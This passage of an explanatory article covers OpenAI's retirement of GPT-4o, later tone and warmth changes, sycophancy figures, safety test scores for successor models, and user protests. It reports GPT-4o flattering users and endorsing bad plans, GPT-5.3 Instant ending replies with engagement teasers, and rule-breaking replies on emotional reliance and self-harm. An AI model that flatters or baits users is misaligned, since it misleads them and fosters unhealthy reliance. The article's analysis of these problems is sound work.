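| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |

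The January change came a week before OpenAI announced the retirement, and the February one came three days before it removed GPT-4o. Someone who tried and liked the replacement in late January would therefore have found it slightly different by the day of the switch. The two changes are compatible, since a reply can be both conversational and calm, but OpenAI was clearly still working out how warm ChatGPT should be.

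The change of 16 March bears most directly on engagement, because a reply that ends by promising three more surprising facts is an obvious way to get the user to send another message. Removing such phrases supports OpenAI's claim that it does not try to maximize time spent. But they were common enough in GPT-5.3 Instant for OpenAI to correct them 13 days after the release, and OpenAI does not explain in its notes how they got there. Users may have rewarded them through their choices, as they had rewarded agreement in GPT-4o.

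OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 had to move again. According to OpenAI's help page on the retirements, old GPT-4o conversations now continue in newer models, so a user who reopens a chat with a long-standing companion gets replies from a different model.

### The adult version

Some of GPT-4o's users may have hoped for a different kind of substitute. In October 2025 Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that would allow erotic conversations for adults. In the retirement announcement, OpenAI said it was still working on a version for over-18s, based on "treating adults like adults", and had begun predicting users' ages in most countries to support this.

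OpenAI delayed the adult version twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that the company wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release an adult version.

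That is more caution than OpenAI showed with GPT-4o, which it restored before it had a test for emotional reliance. It is also the second time within six weeks that OpenAI gave up a product some people would have paid for. But investors were among those who objected, and OpenAI is trying to raise a great deal of money, so it has to worry about its reputation as well as its subscriptions. The decision is therefore not clear evidence that OpenAI put users' well-being ahead of its business.

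### Can a chatbot be warm without being sycophantic?

Sycophancy differs from warmth because it concerns what the model endorses rather than its tone. Suppose a user writes that they are about to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. A warm reply can admire their loyalty and still warn them that they could lose everything. A curt "Sound plan" is cold, but it is sycophantic if the plan is bad. In principle, a warmth control should change the model's tone without changing what it endorses.

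The two may be hard to separate in practice. People who write warmly to someone usually agree with them too, so a model that learns warmth from such writing may also learn to agree. In October 2025, OpenAI tried to guard against one result of this by adding a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when a user treats ChatGPT as a companion. It states what OpenAI intends, and testing is needed to show whether the models follow it.

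OpenAI's own figures show a large fall in sycophancy after GPT-4o. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, reports that 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies in targeted tests were sycophantic, compared with less than 6% of GPT-5's. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers.

But these figures are for the original GPT-5, which protesters called cold, before OpenAI began making it warmer. They show that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy, and the protest suggests that the model lost some warmth in the process. Keeman and Keeman's test, by contrast, scored empathy but not sycophancy.

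A direct answer would require asking the same model the same questions with the Friendly style on and off, then counting how often it endorsed something false or unwise. OpenAI could easily run this test, but its safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, *GPT-5.6* (2026), does not include a sycophancy score or compare styles.

### Results for the newer models

OpenAI does regularly publish each new model's scores on the company's tests of emotional reliance and of delusions, psychosis and mania, starting with its report on GPT-5.1. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same, since a model can flatter someone's business plan without making them dependent on the model.

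The early versions of these tests were close to a worst case. According to the OpenAI report on GPT-5.1, they were typically very long conversations into which the company had inserted bad replies from older models, to see whether the new model would continue in the same way. By August 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users, which try to draw the model into breaking the rules and adapt to what it writes. OpenAI scores a model by the share of its replies that keep to the rules. The table converts those scores into the number of replies per thousand that broke the rules.

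| Rule-breaking replies per 1,000 | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (first version) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 13 | 35 | 11 | 39 | 35 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 16 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 23 |
| Self-harm | 184 | 161 | 33 | 99 | 89 |

The models did not improve steadily. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules more than three times as often as the version of GPT-5.5 it replaced, though OpenAI considers the two largely comparable on that test. It also did worse on self-harm, by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

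OpenAI had also let a live trial outweigh other evidence when it released HH in April 2025. That trial measured whether users liked the model, whereas this one measured harmful replies, a much better basis for going ahead. OpenAI did not publish the live figures, so outsiders cannot check them.

Even with a score of 961 good replies in 1,000, many long conversations could also contain a bad one. If a conversation has 30 replies and each has a 3.9% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.961³⁰, or about 70%. The true figure is probably lower, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations and ordinary users are not trying to make the model fail. But people who talk to a chatbot as a companion have many long conversations, which gives them more chances to get a bad reply.

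The voice models give a further reason for doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's older voice model, a relative of GPT-4o, gave acceptable answers on emotional reliance 88% of the time, compared with 82% for its replacement, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI had built the test around cases that the older model handled badly, which should have favored the newer one. GPT-Live-1 did better on self-harm, scoring 96% to the older model's 89%.

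None of these tests includes the text version of GPT-4o, so they cannot show how much its successors have improved, and users disagree about that. Some were still complaining in September 2026 that ChatGPT flattered everyone. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist's five attempts to make it do so did not support that complaint, but five attempts by one person are not much evidence either way. On the available measurements, the newer models are probably less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but nobody has shown that they stay that way when a user turns up the warmth.

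### Fifteen days' notice

Subscribers had 15 days' notice, enough time to export conversations or move a work project. Altman did not exactly break his promise of "plenty of notice", but 15 days is hard to call plenty. Developers had 91 days to prepare for the loss of chatgpt-4o-latest. Business customers had 64 days before they lost GPT-4o in their custom GPTs, more than four times as long as the subscribers who were most likely to be attached to it.

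OpenAI later gave longer notice for models that far fewer people loved. On 17 September, Jin (2026) reported in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* that GPT-5.5 would leave ChatGPT on 14 October, about four weeks later.

A short notice period can be justified if a model is dangerous, since every extra week exposes more people to it. That concern may have influenced OpenAI, but GPT-4.1 and o4-mini got the same 15 days, and nobody was trying to protect users from those. The short notice also doesn't fit the public explanation well. If the only problem was that few people used GPT-4o, another two months would have cost OpenAI little, because it was going to keep running other versions for developers anyway.

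OpenAI took more care over the announcement than it had in August, when it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. According to the Journal, staff discussed how to break the news respectfully, and the company consulted its well-being council about users who were attached to its models. OpenAI acknowledged in a help document that losing a familiar experience could be upsetting, especially for people who had relied on it in stressful moments. Some users still found the retirement date cruel because it was the day before Valentine's Day.

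The distress was serious in some cases. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, told the Journal that he cried when he heard the news. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England who has an AI companion, feared that the removal could lead to suicides. A longer transition might have helped such people, and OpenAI could have limited it to those who already used the model.

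### What users did next

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, including one that demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o." Wu found that posts with the #keep4o hashtag rose quickly after the announcement and exceeded their August 2025 peak. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It had prepared a substitute, it had far fewer users to lose, and it had announced the date in advance, so the protest could not surprise it.

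It is unclear how many people left for rival products. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) predicted that the new warmth settings would not satisfy GPT-4o's most loyal users. Some of those users tried to build their own versions through the API. Yet very few of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives, including the API and other companies' chatbots. Wu infers that campaigners doubted any replacement was possible. But people who had happily switched to Claude or Gemini had little reason to keep posting under the hashtag, so most of them would be missing from the posts. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how many of GPT-4o's last daily users cancelled their subscriptions.

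The campaign was still going eight months after GPT-4o's retirement. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that many users in a Reddit question-and-answer session with Altman in October 2026 complained that newer models had become stupider and asked for GPT-4o back. On 7 October, a longtime supporter known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, comparing the request to wanting a finished dish without the recipe. BlueBeba also accused OpenAI of retiring GPT-4o as outdated while treating it as too valuable to give away.

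OpenAI has published the weights of other models, including two in August 2025, so it does not object to doing so in principle. Its reported worry about harm is a better reason to refuse. If OpenAI could not contain GPT-4o's risks while it controlled the filters and could send sensitive messages to another model, it would be even less able to contain them in copies on other people's computers, where it would have no control. Unless OpenAI releases the weights, the general public will lose the last two text versions when the company removes them from the API in January. OpenAI recommends that developers switch to GPT-6 Luna.

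People have mourned other models besides GPT-4o. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved over a personality update. In November 2026 ChatGPT's users protested again, this time over the retirement of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that they called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior and the change painful. GPT-5.6 had been ChatGPT's default for less than four months, much too short a time for the kind of attachment that GPT-4o's users described after a year or more. Some of the anger in August 2025 probably also came from people who were simply used to a product and did not want it to change.
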